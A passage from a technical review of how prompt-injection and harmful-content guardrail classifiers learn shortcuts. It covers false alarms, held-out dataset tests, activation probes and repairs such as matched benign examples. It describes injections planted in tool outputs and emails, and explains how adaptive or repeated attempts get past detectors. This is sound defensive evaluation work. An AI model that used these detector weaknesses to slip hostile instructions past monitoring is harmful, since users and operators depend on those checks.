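The deletions are a rough test because they can leave broken sentences, as in the "ignore" example, and because Li and colleagues did not report a control in which they deleted other words. The true effect of the trigger words is larger than it appears in the table if broken grammar makes a prompt look more like an attack, and smaller if deleting any three words makes it look less like one.

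The rates also vary between studies. On the same 113 prompts, Lakera Guard raised 23 false alarms in Li and Liu's test and 66 in this one. Lakera may have changed its commercial service between the tests. But the count for Deepset, an open model, also differed, at 109 and 99, so the two teams probably ran the guardrails differently. A buyer should repeat the test on the exact version and settings they plan to use.

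Li and colleagues also asked chat models whether each prompt was an injection. They tested Llama 3 and Mistral, each in its original form and after training with SecAlign or a similar defence, StruQ. No model flagged more than 16% of the trigger prompts, and Mistral with SecAlign flagged none.

### Position and topic

The effect of position was much larger, at least in the chat models. Li and colleagues put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and counted a refusal whenever they could not extract an answer. These are the refusal rates, in percent, on questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects:

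| Model | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, original | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5 | 34.0 |
| Mistral, original | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4 | 62.2 |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1 | 89.6 |

The Llama results may show the defence working as intended. Li and colleagues put the second question in a separate section marked as input, and StruQ trains models to give such sections less authority than the instructions. This can't explain the Mistral results, because both questions were in the same section of the prompt. When Li and colleagues put five questions in one prompt, Mistral with StruQ answered the second and later questions far less often.

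The position test did not cover guardrail classifiers, but Lek and colleagues ran a similar test on them. They placed the decisive words at the beginning, middle or end of a prompt and added increasing amounts of harmless filler. Several guardrails performed much worse when the words came early in a long prompt. A tester should therefore put the suspect word and the control word in the same position, and try more than one position.

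Li and colleagues' evidence that topic matters is weak. Average accuracy on three sets of exam questions fell from 31.6% to 12.8% for Llama 3 with StruQ and to 22.4% with SecAlign. For Mistral, it fell from 23.3% to 12.1% with StruQ and to 10.1% with SecAlign. They attribute the falls to subjects that the defences' training data do not cover. But three of the four averages for the defended models match, to within rounding, the averages from prompts containing two questions, where the models often failed to answer the second. When only the first questions are counted, the falls shrink to between 3 and 7 points. Li and colleagues also made no comparison with familiar topics, so even these smaller falls could reflect a general loss of ability.

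### Alarming words with harmless meanings

NotInject tests words associated with injections. For guardrails that detect harmful content, the usual equivalent is XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024), which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones (*PL-Guard*, 2026). The safe prompts use alarming words in harmless senses. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu give the example "How can I not bomb the test at school?" in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026). The unsafe prompts provide a contrast, so a guardrail can't do well on both sets just by reacting to such words or by ignoring them.

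Islam and colleagues tested their new guardrail, LR-Guard, and compared it with Arbiter, which they had presented in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026). Both models weigh a safe and an unsafe reading of each prompt. The counts for Meta's two guardrails below follow from the precision and detection rates in the same comparison, assuming the same 450 prompts:

| Guardrail | False alarms on 250 safe prompts | Missed among 200 unsafe prompts |
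|---|---|---|
| LR-Guard | 10 (4.0%) | 9 (4.5%) |
| Arbiter | 12 (4.8%) | 6 (3.0%) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 (3.2%) | 40 (20.0%) |
| Llama Guard 4 | 17 (6.8%) | 45 (22.5%) |

LR-Guard and Arbiter differ by only two false alarms, which is too few to rank them. Llama Guard 3 has the fewest false alarms, but it misses a fifth of the unsafe prompts. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports a more extreme example, a model for Indian languages that refused none of the safe prompts and complied with 41% of the unsafe ones. Some XSTest results, including those in *IndicGuard* and *PL-Guard*, measure whether an assistant finally refuses, so they are not directly comparable with a classifier's false-alarm rate, because the assistant may refuse a prompt on its own.

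XSTest has been public for years, and some developers have trained on it. InjecGuard's training data include all 450 XSTest prompts as benign examples, presumably because none is an injection. XSTest therefore isn't an independent test of that classifier.

A good result on XSTest may not carry over to similar prompts. Lek and colleagues compared 13 guardrails on XSTest and on the harmless part of PHTest, another collection of innocent questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard had the highest F1 score on XSTest, at 94.55, but flagged 23% of the harmless PHTest prompts. Llama Guard 3 scored 88.41 on XSTest and flagged only 5% of the harmless PHTest prompts.

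## Testing on datasets the classifier has never seen

Matched prompts and collections such as XSTest show how a classifier handles words that somebody already suspects. A developer can also test the classifier on whole datasets that were kept out of training, which can expose a problem even if nobody has guessed which feature is responsible.

### Why a random split hides shortcuts

Developers usually test a classifier on a randomly chosen part of their data. Cross-validation repeats this by dividing the data into, say, five parts and testing on each part after training on the other four. Either way, the test prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts and have the same uneven features.

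In the invented dataset from earlier, one word occurs in 300 attacks and 30 benign prompts. A test set drawn from a random tenth of the data would have about 30 of those attacks and three of those benign prompts. A classifier that flagged every prompt containing the word would correctly classify about 91% of those prompts in both training and testing, so this shortcut would score well on the test.

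Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, trained the same classifier on two splits of 5,441 synthetic prompts. On a random split, its accuracy was 100%, but 70.1% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. The other split used new documents and new wording in the test, and excluded three types of attack from training. Accuracy fell to 75.5%, on a test where flagging every prompt would have scored 66%.

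Shire and Kim put every paraphrase and altered copy of a source prompt in the same part of the split. This helps, but it doesn't remove features that unrelated prompts share. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of hidden instructions in PDF files, also kept versions of the same document together, yet a classifier based only on word counts got a perfect score on 2,919 held-out documents. The researchers didn't accept that score as clean evidence because their audit had found shortcuts.

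They also retrained their main detector on shuffled labels, and its performance dropped to chance. This is a common check for leaks between training and test data, but it can't rule out shortcuts. Shuffling also breaks the link between a shortcut and the label, so a classifier that relied entirely on shortcuts would drop to chance as well and pass the check.

### The leave-one-dataset-out procedure

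1. Merge datasets that share an origin, and remove near-duplicates across the rest.
2. Set one dataset aside completely.
3. Train a new classifier on all the others. Choose every setting, including the threshold, without using the dataset that was set aside.
4. Score the prompts in that dataset.
5. Return it to the pool and repeat with the next dataset, until each has served once as the test.
6. Run ordinary cross-validation on the same data and compare the results.

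Fomin first merged the small Gandalf dataset into Mosscap because both use the same system prompt about a password. An audit of the benchmark found that 10.5% of prompts had exact copies in another dataset. All were benign, so the results on unseen benign data may be slightly too good. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) describes a stricter rule for cross-validating a commercial detector, under which prompts are grouped if they share about 80% of their five-character strings.

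The test requires training one classifier per dataset. Each logistic regression takes minutes to train, but repeatedly fine-tuning a large model can take too much compute. A developer who can't do all the runs can hold out only a few very different datasets.

A held-out dataset that contains only attacks gives a detection rate, and one that contains only benign prompts gives a false-alarm rate, but neither gives an AUROC on its own. Researchers therefore often pool the scores from all the held-out datasets, even though those scores come from different classifiers. If one classifier gives an attack 0.4 and a benign prompt 0.1, and another gives 0.9 and 0.6, each ranks its own pair correctly, yet the pooled AUROC is only 0.75. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) instead compares each dataset's attacks with one shared set of benign prompts, which gives every attack dataset its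 own AUROC.

### What happened on unseen datasets

Fomin ran the test on 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts, using probes on four language models. After the merger, 17 datasets took turns as the test set. The AUROCs below are pooled:

| Language model | Cross-validation | Unseen datasets | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
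| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The gaps are as published. The rounded scores in the last row differ by 16.9 points.)

For Llama, a benign prompt scored higher than an attack in about 1 in 250 benign-attack pairs under cross-validation, but in 1 in 11 on unseen datasets. Pooling scores from different classifiers may explain some of the increase. On the other hand, Fomin chose which layer of the Gemma and Qwen models to probe by accuracy on the unseen datasets, which makes the results for those models look slightly better.

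Six of the datasets come with an official test set. Fomin could therefore compare accuracy on new prompts from a familiar dataset with accuracy when the classifier had never seen the dataset. These are the results for Llama at a threshold of 0.5, in percent:

| Dataset | Share of attacks | Familiar dataset | Unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50 | 94.5 | 69.1 |
| Mosscap | 100 | 99.5 | 79.4 |
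| Qualifire | 40 | 95.8 | 77.8 |
| Enron | 0 | 99.2 | 82.6 |
| Deepset | 37 | 80.2 | 77.7 |
| SafeGuard | 30 | 97.9 | 96.7 |

The false-alarm rate on the Enron e-mails rose from 0.8% to 17.4%, and the rate of missed attacks on Mosscap rose from 0.5% to 20.6%. The two columns use different samples of each dataset, and Deepset's official test set has only 116 prompts, so small differences mean little.

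A probe could perform very differently on similar datasets. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of plainly harmful requests, but the Llama probe caught 90.8% of the first and 42.8% of the second. On BIPIA, which hides instructions in e-mails, tables and code, the Llama probe was 63.1% accurate, though flagging everything would have been 95% accurate. It caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which come in the output of software tools, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

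In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) repeated the test on 29 datasets with five probe designs. Mean AUROC on the seven datasets with both labels ranged from 0.81 to 0.92 across designs, compared with 0.998 for a linear probe in cross-validation. The results depended more on which dataset was held out than on the probe design.

Their linear probe caught every attack in InjecAgent, but it flagged 99.6% of the prompts in APIGen-MT and 92.7% of those in xLAM, two benign datasets about using software tools. The perfect detection rate may therefore be due more to the format of tool data than to the injections. A result on an attack-only dataset is hard to interpret without also testing benign prompts in the same format.

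Wang and colleagues found even larger drops when they trained probes on only one benign and one malicious dataset. Their Llama-3.1-8B probe was 99.5% accurate on new prompts from those two datasets, but caught only 41.7% of AdvBench and 29.0% of HarmBench. A probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama caught only 16.7% and 13.0%.

### Predicting which dataset a prompt came from

An easier check is to train a classifier to predict each example's source dataset instead of its attack label. Computer vision researchers have used this test since Torralba and Efros introduced it in 2011 as "Name That Dataset", according to *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024). If the classifier does no better than guessing, source-specific shortcuts are unlikely to be a serious problem.

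Fomin's source classifier was 96.6% accurate, compared with about 5.6% for guessing. It reached 89.1% when it worked directly from the language model's activations.

High accuracy doesn't show which clues a classifier used to identify the source. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, found that image classifiers could identify a dataset from traces of the pictures' original resolution. When they grouped the pictures by content instead, the groups matched the datasets little better than chance. In prompts, the clue could be a contest's layout, which is a likely shortcut, or just the subject, which unsurprisingly can distinguish Enron e-mails from general-knowledge questions.

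It also doesn't show that the guardrail classifier uses those clues. To look for signs that it does, Fomin found the 16 directions in the activations that best separated the datasets, and measured how much of the attack probe's weight lay along them. The share was 9.2%, compared with 0.4% for 16 random directions. This indicates some overlap between the features that identify a source and those that the probe uses to recognise attacks, but it doesn't prove that the source features cause the errors.

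### Features that depend on one dataset

Individual activations are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts the activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given token. Ideally, each feature represents one recognisable concept, such as role-play or a mention of explosives. The autoencoder that Fomin used for Llama converts 4,096 activations into 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active at a time.

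Fomin trained a probe on these features and then retrained it with each dataset left out in turn. The retention score measures how well a feature keeps its weight:

r = smallest value, over all datasets i, of (weight without dataset i / weight with all datasets)

Suppose a probe trained on three datasets gives two features the same weight:

| Training data | Role-play feature | Contest-layout feature |
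|---|---|---|
| All three datasets | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Without dataset A | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Without dataset B | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Without dataset C | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Retention score | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The role-play feature keeps most of its weight whichever dataset is left out, but the contest-layout feature loses nearly all of it without dataset C. A negative score would mean a feature had switched to indicating the other label.

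Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its score was below 0.5. By this definition, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights in the Llama probe were shortcuts (28%), as were 22 of 50 in the Gemma probe (44%). The share depends heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, it was 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7. It also rose as more features were included, from 25% of the top 20 to 43% of the top 200.

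Most of the Llama shortcuts depended on datasets that contain only attacks, and six depended on Mosscap alone. Counting how often each feature was active in attacks and in benign prompts would not have reliably identified the shortcuts. Six of the 14 shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often in attacks, but so were 23 of the 36 stable features.

A feature can have a low score and still be relevant to harm. If only one dataset contains attacks in tool output, a feature that correctly recognises such attacks will lose weight when that dataset is left out. Weight can also shift between two features that usually occur together when the data change. Since the score is the smallest of many ratios, one such change is enough to make a useful feature look like a shortcut. The score is best used to choose which features to examine.

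### The shortcuts found may not cause the gap

Removing these features barely changed the results on unseen datasets, though it should have helped if they caused the poor performance there. When Fomin removed all 14 from the Llama probe, the mean AUROC on unseen datasets with both labels went from 0.867 to 0.866. The score rose by 2.8 points on Deepset and fell by 2.4 on Jayavibhav. Fomin suggests that other features took over, and does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap between seen and unseen datasets. Several standard repairs also failed to close it.

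*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports a similar result on three other classification tasks. Removing features that looked spurious improved performance slightly, but by much less than it had dropped on unfamiliar data. The researchers concluded that spurious correlations were not the main reason for the drop.

The gap also remains on datasets that contain both labels. On five of them, accuracy was 12.5 points lower on average in the leave-one-dataset-out test than in cross-validation. This excludes BIPIA, which is 95% attacks; including it raises the gap to 41.1 points. Knowing which of the five datasets an example comes from isn't enough to know its label, but a classifier could still learn cues that work only within one dataset, so the result doesn't rule out shortcuts.

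A classifier might also do badly on a new dataset for reasons other than shortcuts. It may never have seen that type of attack. When Akhi added 24 examples of two missing attack types to the training data, the score on a related test rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. The dataset may also define an attack differently. *GuardNet (2026)* reports that ProtectAI's classifier had an F1 score of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, and treats this as a sign of memorisation. But ProtectAI's model is an injection detector and the attacks in JBB-Behaviors are plain requests for harmful content, so it might have failed even without any shortcuts.

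New prompts can also simply be harder. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that Qwen3Guard-8B did 57.2 points worse on new prompts than on public benchmarks, while a version of Granite Guardian did only 6.5 points worse. The new prompts used context to make harmful requests less obvious, whereas most of the public ones were explicit.

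An experiment by Wang and colleagues gives better evidence that shortcuts mislead probes. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts with something harmless while keeping the structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A Llama probe trained on Alpaca and AdvBench correctly labelled only 20.6% of the altered AdvBench prompts as benign. After GPT-4o reworded the same harmless questions, the probe labelled 96.0% correctly, so the phrasing clearly affected its verdicts. It is still unknown how much of the gap in Fomin's test comes from such cues.

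### Choosing the datasets to hold out

Held-out datasets should differ from the training data in the ways that real traffic will. If two datasets came from the same contest or generator, holding out only one of them is too easy a test. Holding out a whole category of datasets better tests how a classifier will handle a new kind of attack. Fomin held out AdvBench and HarmBench together, and accuracy on the two fell to 44.6%, from 71.1% when the classifier could train on one of them.

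Holding out several datasets for different purposes is useful. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* used one unseen test set for jailbreaks, another that combined injections with the harmless prompts in NotInject, and a third with a more ordinary mix of injections and benign prompts. Evaluators should report results for each dataset and attack type, because an average can hide a type the classifier nearly always misses.

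At least one benign dataset should come from real users. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set a detector's threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated instruction set. At the same threshold, the detector flagged 12% to 27% of real chatbot prompts, depending on the language model.

The format of the test data should also match what the guardrail will read. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared 15 released injection detectors, with each threshold set to flag 1% of the benign inputs. PIGuard (formerly InjecGuard) was the best on BIPIA, catching 95.1% of attacks, but caught only 2.1% on AgentDojo, a test built from tool outputs. Its training data included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. The training data also included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but only in short prompts. When Liu placed all 62 in tool outputs, PIGuard caught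 52.1% of the outputs with attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those with unfamiliar attacks, so training on the words of an attack didn't help when the surrounding format was new.

Liu's test is closer to what a buyer can do, since a buyer can't retrain a finished product with a dataset left out. If the vendor publishes the training data, the buyer should search it for the test prompts. Otherwise, the safest choice is to test on prompts collected privately from the buyer's own application. Developers should also keep one dataset untouched until the end, because repeatedly adjusting a classifier to improve its scores on held-out datasets gradually makes those datasets part of its development.

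### Attackers who adapt

Good scores on every held-out dataset are weak evidence that a guardrail will stop an attacker who studies it. The attacks in these datasets were fixed before the test, while a real attacker can see which attempts fail and change the next one. Liu therefore calls the detection rates in the comparison upper bounds, and Fomin cites work in which adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences.

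Even an unskilled attacker can get past a classifier by trying repeatedly. If a classifier catches 90% of attacks and its misses are independent, someone who makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of getting at least one through. Developers therefore need separate tests in which people or automated systems try to get past the classifier.

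## Repairing the data and the model

A developer can fix a shortcut by changing the training examples, changing how much each example counts in training, or editing the finished model. Adding new examples has worked best so far, because they can supply what the data lack, such as harmless prompts worded like attacks. Reweighting can only use existing examples, and editing the model only works on a shortcut that somebody has identified.

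### Adding harmless prompts that contain the trigger words

The repair that produced InjecGuard starts with the token-wise recheck, which lists the tokens that a trained classifier flags when they appear alone. Li and Liu had GPT-4o-mini write harmless sentences around random combinations of one, two or three of these tokens, then had a language model screen the sentences for injections. They added the sentences to the training data and trained a new classifier from scratch. They report generating 1,000 sentences, but the published training set lists 762, perhaps because the screening removed the rest.

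Naive Bayes gives a rough idea of how many examples a repair needs. In the invented training set, a word that appeared in 300 of 15,000 attacks and 30 of 60,000 benign prompts added 3.69 to the log-odds of an attack. Adding 100 harmless prompts that contain the word lowers this to 2.22, and the harmless question's score falls from 0.69 to 0.34. Removing the word's weight would take about 1,200 such prompts. Dividing 1,000 sentences among a long list of trigger words would therefore reduce each word's weight only slightly, unless the classifier generalises from one word to the next.

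Li and Liu trained several versions of their classifier to separate the effects of the changes. All figures are percentages of correct verdicts, and the 74.8 follows from the published average:

| Training | Trigger-word prompts (NotInject) | Ordinary benign prompts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 75.22 | 78.53 | 70.17 |
| Original data and 435 attacks in new formats | 64.31 | 81.36 | 75.95 |
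| Original data and harmless sentences, from scratch | 89.38 | 84.73 | 71.57 |
| Both additions, by fine-tuning the existing classifier | 68.14 | 82.11 | 74.8 |
| Both additions, from scratch | 87.32 | 85.74 | 77.39 |

The 435 attacks in formats such as CSV made up less than 1% of the data. They improved detection, but false alarms on the 339 NotInject prompts rose from 84 to 121, as one would expect when all the added examples have the same label. Adding the harmless sentences and retraining from scratch cut the false alarms to 43. Fine-tuning the existing classifier instead left 108, and Li and Liu do not explain why fine-tuning was so much less effective.

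Some of these differences could be due to chance, since Li and Liu report no repeated runs. Shire and Kim trained a detector on the same DeBERTa base model five times, changing only the random seed. Its F1 score on ordinary test data hardly changed, but its false-alarm rate on harmless security-related prompts had a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points. If InjecGuard varies as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 6.7 points. In that case, the 11-point drop after adding the attacks is only suggestive, but the 23-point recovery is very unlikely to be due to chance.

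More seriously, the repair data resemble the test data. Li and Liu used the same model and the same written instructions to generate both the harmless training sentences and NotInject, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise that style as benign. On a separate set of difficult harmless prompts from PINT, a benchmark by the security company Lakera, the repair raised accuracy from 87.86% to 91.15%. This removed about a quarter of the false alarms, compared with almost two thirds on NotInject.

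Increasing the number of added sentences from 500 to 2,000 raised the classifier's accuracy on NotInject from 74.63% to 92.63%, but lowered the share of attacks it caught from 80.55% to 71.12%. Li and Liu chose 1,000 because it gave the best average of the three accuracies, 83.48% against 83.24% for 2,000. That average includes NotInject, so they chose the setting partly by using the same benchmark they then used to evaluate it.

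The paper claims a 30.8% improvement over the best existing model. This gain is relative. ProtectAI v2 had an average accuracy of 63.81%, and the new model reached 83.48%, a difference of just under 20 percentage points. Lakera's commercial guardrail averaged 77.23% and GPT-4o 85.53%. In the later PIGuard version of the paper, Li and colleagues give the gain as 30.4%.

### When the new prompts are too much alike

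Shire and Kim tested the same kind of repair, adding harmless training prompts with attack-like features, on two sorts of harmless security-related prompts. Before the repair, their DeBERTa detector flagged 48% of prompts written for the benchmark and 31% of prompts taken from public collections. The repair nearly eliminated false alarms on the purpose-written prompts, but most of those on the public prompts remained, leaving the rate far above their 10% target. A larger pool of added prompts didn't solve this problem. A second architecture, DistilBERT, showed the same pattern.

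They found that injection-like structure caused most of the false alarms and that the source had a smaller, separate effect. They did not test additions that match the public prompts. Still, the result is a good reason to collect harmless examples from several sources, preferably including the application's own traffic, and to vary their layout as well as their vocabulary.

*NotInject* can also serve as training data, but then it is no longer an independent test. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) compared a detection system trained with and without part of it. On 113 held-out NotInject prompts, the system raised six false alarms without this training and none with it. Its average F1 score rose from 0.038 to 0.451 with the training, which is still low. Moving the threshold was a poor substitute, as one detector caught only 36.9% of the attacks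 in BIPIA when the researchers set its threshold to flag about 5% of NotInject prompts.

Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *CAPTURE*, generated both attacks and harmless prompts to suit an application's context. They report that a guardrail trained on these examples missed far fewer attacks and wrongly flagged far fewer harmless prompts on their own test sets, and that it also generalised to external benchmarks.

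### Matched negatives for conversations

Shortcuts aren't always words. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) found that probes can react to the point in a conversation where an attack usually arrives. They studied six open models, with 8 to 31 billion parameters, acting as agents in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, an office workspace, Slack and travel booking. In each run, the agent carries out a user's task through a series of tool calls, and an attacker may have planted a request in what the tools return. They collected about 23,000 runs per model.

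Researchers usually train such probes on attacked runs alone. They label the moment just after the agent reads the injected text as an attack and every other moment in the run as benign. But injections arrive at predictable points and make the tool output longer. To test how well these cues predict the label, Kale and Vishwanath trained a logistic regression on seven numbers. Four described the position in the conversation, such as the number of messages so far, and three measured the length of the prompt and tool outputs. Without using the text itself or the model's activations, this classifier had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the probes. Position alone gave an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.86.

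They then built harder tests by keeping the agent at the same point in its task and changing only the text. For example, the agent has just opened a bill that the user wants to pay. In the real attack, the bill contains a formatted block with the attacker's request. The table lists four other versions, with the median percentage flagged across the six models at a threshold of 0.5. In each cell, the first figure is for applications that the probe saw in training and the second is for new applications.

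| Text in the file | Correct verdict | Standard probe | Different classifier, standard data | Same classifier, matched negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bill alone (clean twin) | Benign | 80 / 70 | 59 / 39 | 17 / 6 |
| A harmless notice in the attack's formatting (look-alike) | Benign | 98 / 94 | 95 / 81 | 11 / 10 |
| A harmless instruction to a human reader | Benign | 90 / 82 | 81 / 58 | 33 / 15 |
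| The attacker's request as plain text | Attack | 98 / 95 | 97 / 89 | 96 / 58 |

The repair adds matched negatives to the training data. For each attack that uses the formatted block, Kale and Vishwanath added a clean twin at the same position in the conversation and a look-alike with the same position and formatting. They also added the plain-text version, labeled as an attack, so that formatting alone would not indicate the label. Finally, they added all the other moments from runs without an injection. Each model's data for the familiar applications had roughly 5,000 attack examples and 12,000 to 19,000 benign ones, and only about 450 to 580 attacks received matched versions.

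In familiar applications, false alarms fell from 80% to 17% on clean twins and from 98% to 11% on look-alikes. Part of the drop on clean twins came from replacing the standard probe with a more strongly regularised logistic regression, which discourages large weights. With this classifier, the new data cut the rates from 59% to 17% on clean twins and from 95% to 11% on look-alikes. The standard test would not have shown this improvement, because all three probes scored close to 1.00 on it. On a test that compared each attack with its clean twin, the median AUROC rose from 0.87 to 0.92 with the new classifier and to 0.98 with the new data.

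#### Which additions did the work

Kale and Vishwanath also made the additions separately, keeping the same classifier. These are median false-alarm rates in familiar applications, in percent:

| Training data | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard data | 57 | 96 | 85 |
| With benign moments from other positions | 45 | 94 | 80 |
| With clean twins | 22 | 89 | 50 |
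| With look-alikes | 37 | 12 | 42 |
| With clean twins and look-alikes | 16 | 9 | 26 |

Benign examples helped much more when they came from the same moments as the attacks. The number of examples can't explain this, because the control in the second row added as many benign moments as the clean twins did. A developer needs both clean twins and look-alikes, because each shortcut requires its own contrasting examples. Clean twins did little to fix the formatting shortcut, and look-alikes left many false alarms on the twins.

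Kale and Vishwanath suggest adding look-alikes in every attack template, because their training look-alikes all used one template and the repair only partly carried over to others. When they put harmless notices into two other templates, the repaired probe flagged 49% in familiar applications and 21% in new ones. That was better than the 92% and 69% for the same probe trained on standard data, but much worse than the 11% and 10% for the template it had trained on.

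#### What the repair costs in new applications

To test the probes on new applications, Kale and Vishwanath trained on two of the four applications and tested on the other two, in every combination. False alarms stayed low, but the repaired probe flagged only 58% of plain-text attacks, compared with 95% for the standard probe. Some of this loss comes from the threshold, because the repaired probe generally gave lower scores. The repaired probe was more reliable at ranking plain-text attacks above their clean twins, with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the standard probe.

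The results also depended on the model. With thresholds set to flag 5% of clean twins, the repaired probe caught 82% of formatted attacks on Gemma-4-31B, compared with 30% for the standard probe. Both caught 91% on gpt-oss-20b. On the smaller Nemotron model, the repaired probe caught 54% and the standard probe 59%. Both were weak on Qwen3.5-9B, at 31% and 23%. Training on three applications instead of two made little difference.

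Depending on the model, the agents carried out the attacker's task in only 9% to 30% of runs with the formatted template. Kale and Vishwanath therefore also measured what share of successful attacks each probe caught when its threshold was set to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications. In familiar applications, the median rose from 79% for the standard probe to 95% for the repaired one, but the new classifier alone reached 91%. In new applications, the repaired probe caught 82% and the standard probe 80%. When the threshold was set on the new application's own traffic, the repaired probe caught 74% and the standard probe 87%. The repair is clearly useful for avoiding false alarms, but the evidence that it catches more successful attacks is mixed.

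Reducing false alarms matters even when a filter blocks nothing itself and only sends flagged outputs to a slower second check, as in the arrangement that Kale and Vishwanath consider. At the default threshold in familiar applications, the standard probe would send 315,000 of every million tool outputs to the second check and the repaired probe would send 74,000, assuming that 1% contain attacks. At one second each, the checks would take about 88 hours with the standard probe and 21 hours with the repaired one.

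The same data also repaired a classifier that used only counts of words and word pairs from the latest tool output. In familiar applications, its false alarm rate on look-alikes fell from 81% to 4%, but its detection rate for plain-text attacks also fell, from 92% to 85%. In new applications, it flagged no plain-text attacks at a threshold of 0.5, with or without the new data.

All these results come from one simulated benchmark, AgentDojo. It reuses the same attacker account within each application, so a classifier could partly rely on that account's number or address in familiar applications. The study also did not test attackers who adapt to the probe. But the procedure is easy to apply to ordinary prompt classifiers. For every group of attacks, developers find or write benign examples that match its source, position, length and formatting.

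### Changing how much each example counts

Instead of adding examples, a developer can give some of them more influence. Training then minimises

total loss = Σ wᵢ × (loss on example i)

where wᵢ is the weight of example i. Class balancing chooses the weights so that attacks and benign prompts have equal totals. It leaves token–label imbalance as it was.

Group reweighting can correct the imbalance by using the suspect word to define the groups. Giving all four groups in the invented dataset the same total weight produces these weights:

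| Group | Prompts | Weight of each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks with the word | 300 | 62.5 |
| Attacks without the word | 14,700 | 1.28 |
| Benign prompts with the word | 30 | 625 |
| Benign prompts without the word | 59,970 | 0.31 |

The word now occurs in half of each class by weight, so in naive Bayes it contributes nothing. But 30 prompts now carry a quarter of the total training weight, and a large network could memorise them. If one is mislabelled, the error counts 625 times. Reweighting also can't help when a group is empty. WildGuardMix has no harmful responses that contain a refusal, and a format found only in a contest that supplies nothing but attacks has no benign examples.

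Two variants adjust the weights during training. Group DRO concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest average loss. Just Train Twice trains a first model, gives more weight to the examples it gets wrong, and trains again, so the groups don't have to be defined. Fomin points out that both methods use group labels or mistakes to identify the shortcut, whereas in pooled prompt data the dataset itself is the shortcut. If every prompt in a dataset has the same label, a model that recognises the dataset makes few mistakes on it, so Just Train Twice would give more weight to few of its prompts. It would also give more weight to mislabelled prompts.

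Adversarial training on source identity tries to make the sources indistinguishable. (The "adversary" is part of the training setup, not an attacker.) One network converts each prompt into an internal representation. From this, one classifier predicts attack or benign and another predicts the source dataset. The source classifier learns to succeed, while the shared network learns to minimise

label loss − λ × source loss

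so it is rewarded for making the source hard to predict. The constant λ sets the balance between the two aims. When datasets contain only one label, the aims conflict. Knowing that a prompt is an attack already rules out every benign-only dataset, so a representation that hid the source completely would also have to hide the label.

Fomin tried this and six other repairs, six of them on Llama-3.1-8B and the last one below on Gemma-3-27B. The changes are in percentage points on unseen datasets, apparently of accuracy:

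| Repair | Change |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training on source identity | +0.4 |
| Removing 16 directions that identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weights inversely proportional to dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weights inversely proportional to the square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
| Equal weight for each category of attack | −0.8 |
| Class balancing, within datasets or overall | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Setting 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

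None of them closed the gap between familiar and unseen datasets, which was 8.4 points of AUROC for Llama. The best change was under one point, even though the probe had plenty of room to improve. That change is not directly comparable to the 8.4-point gap, because the two were measured differently. The class-balancing result is not very informative, because Fomin's standard probe already used class balancing.

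The averages combine large gains on some datasets with large losses on others. Removing the 16 directions raised accuracy on the LLMail e-mail attacks by 21.4 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect, so the classifier had evidently been using some of the information in the original 16 to recognise attacks. Adversarial training raised accuracy by 13 points on BIPIA and lowered it by 9 on Mosscap, and Fomin found no settings that both improved overall accuracy and gave stable results across seeds. The tuning was not exhaustive, and other settings or fully fine-tuned classifiers might do better.

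Li and Liu report a similar trade-off for an existing method that uses regularisation to discourage a model from relying on shortcuts. Applying this method to InjecGuard instead of using the harmless sentences raised accuracy on NotInject from 64.31% to 86.73%, almost as much as the sentences did. But it lowered accuracy on attacks from 75.95% to 65.53%, while the sentences raised it.

### Switching off parts of a trained model

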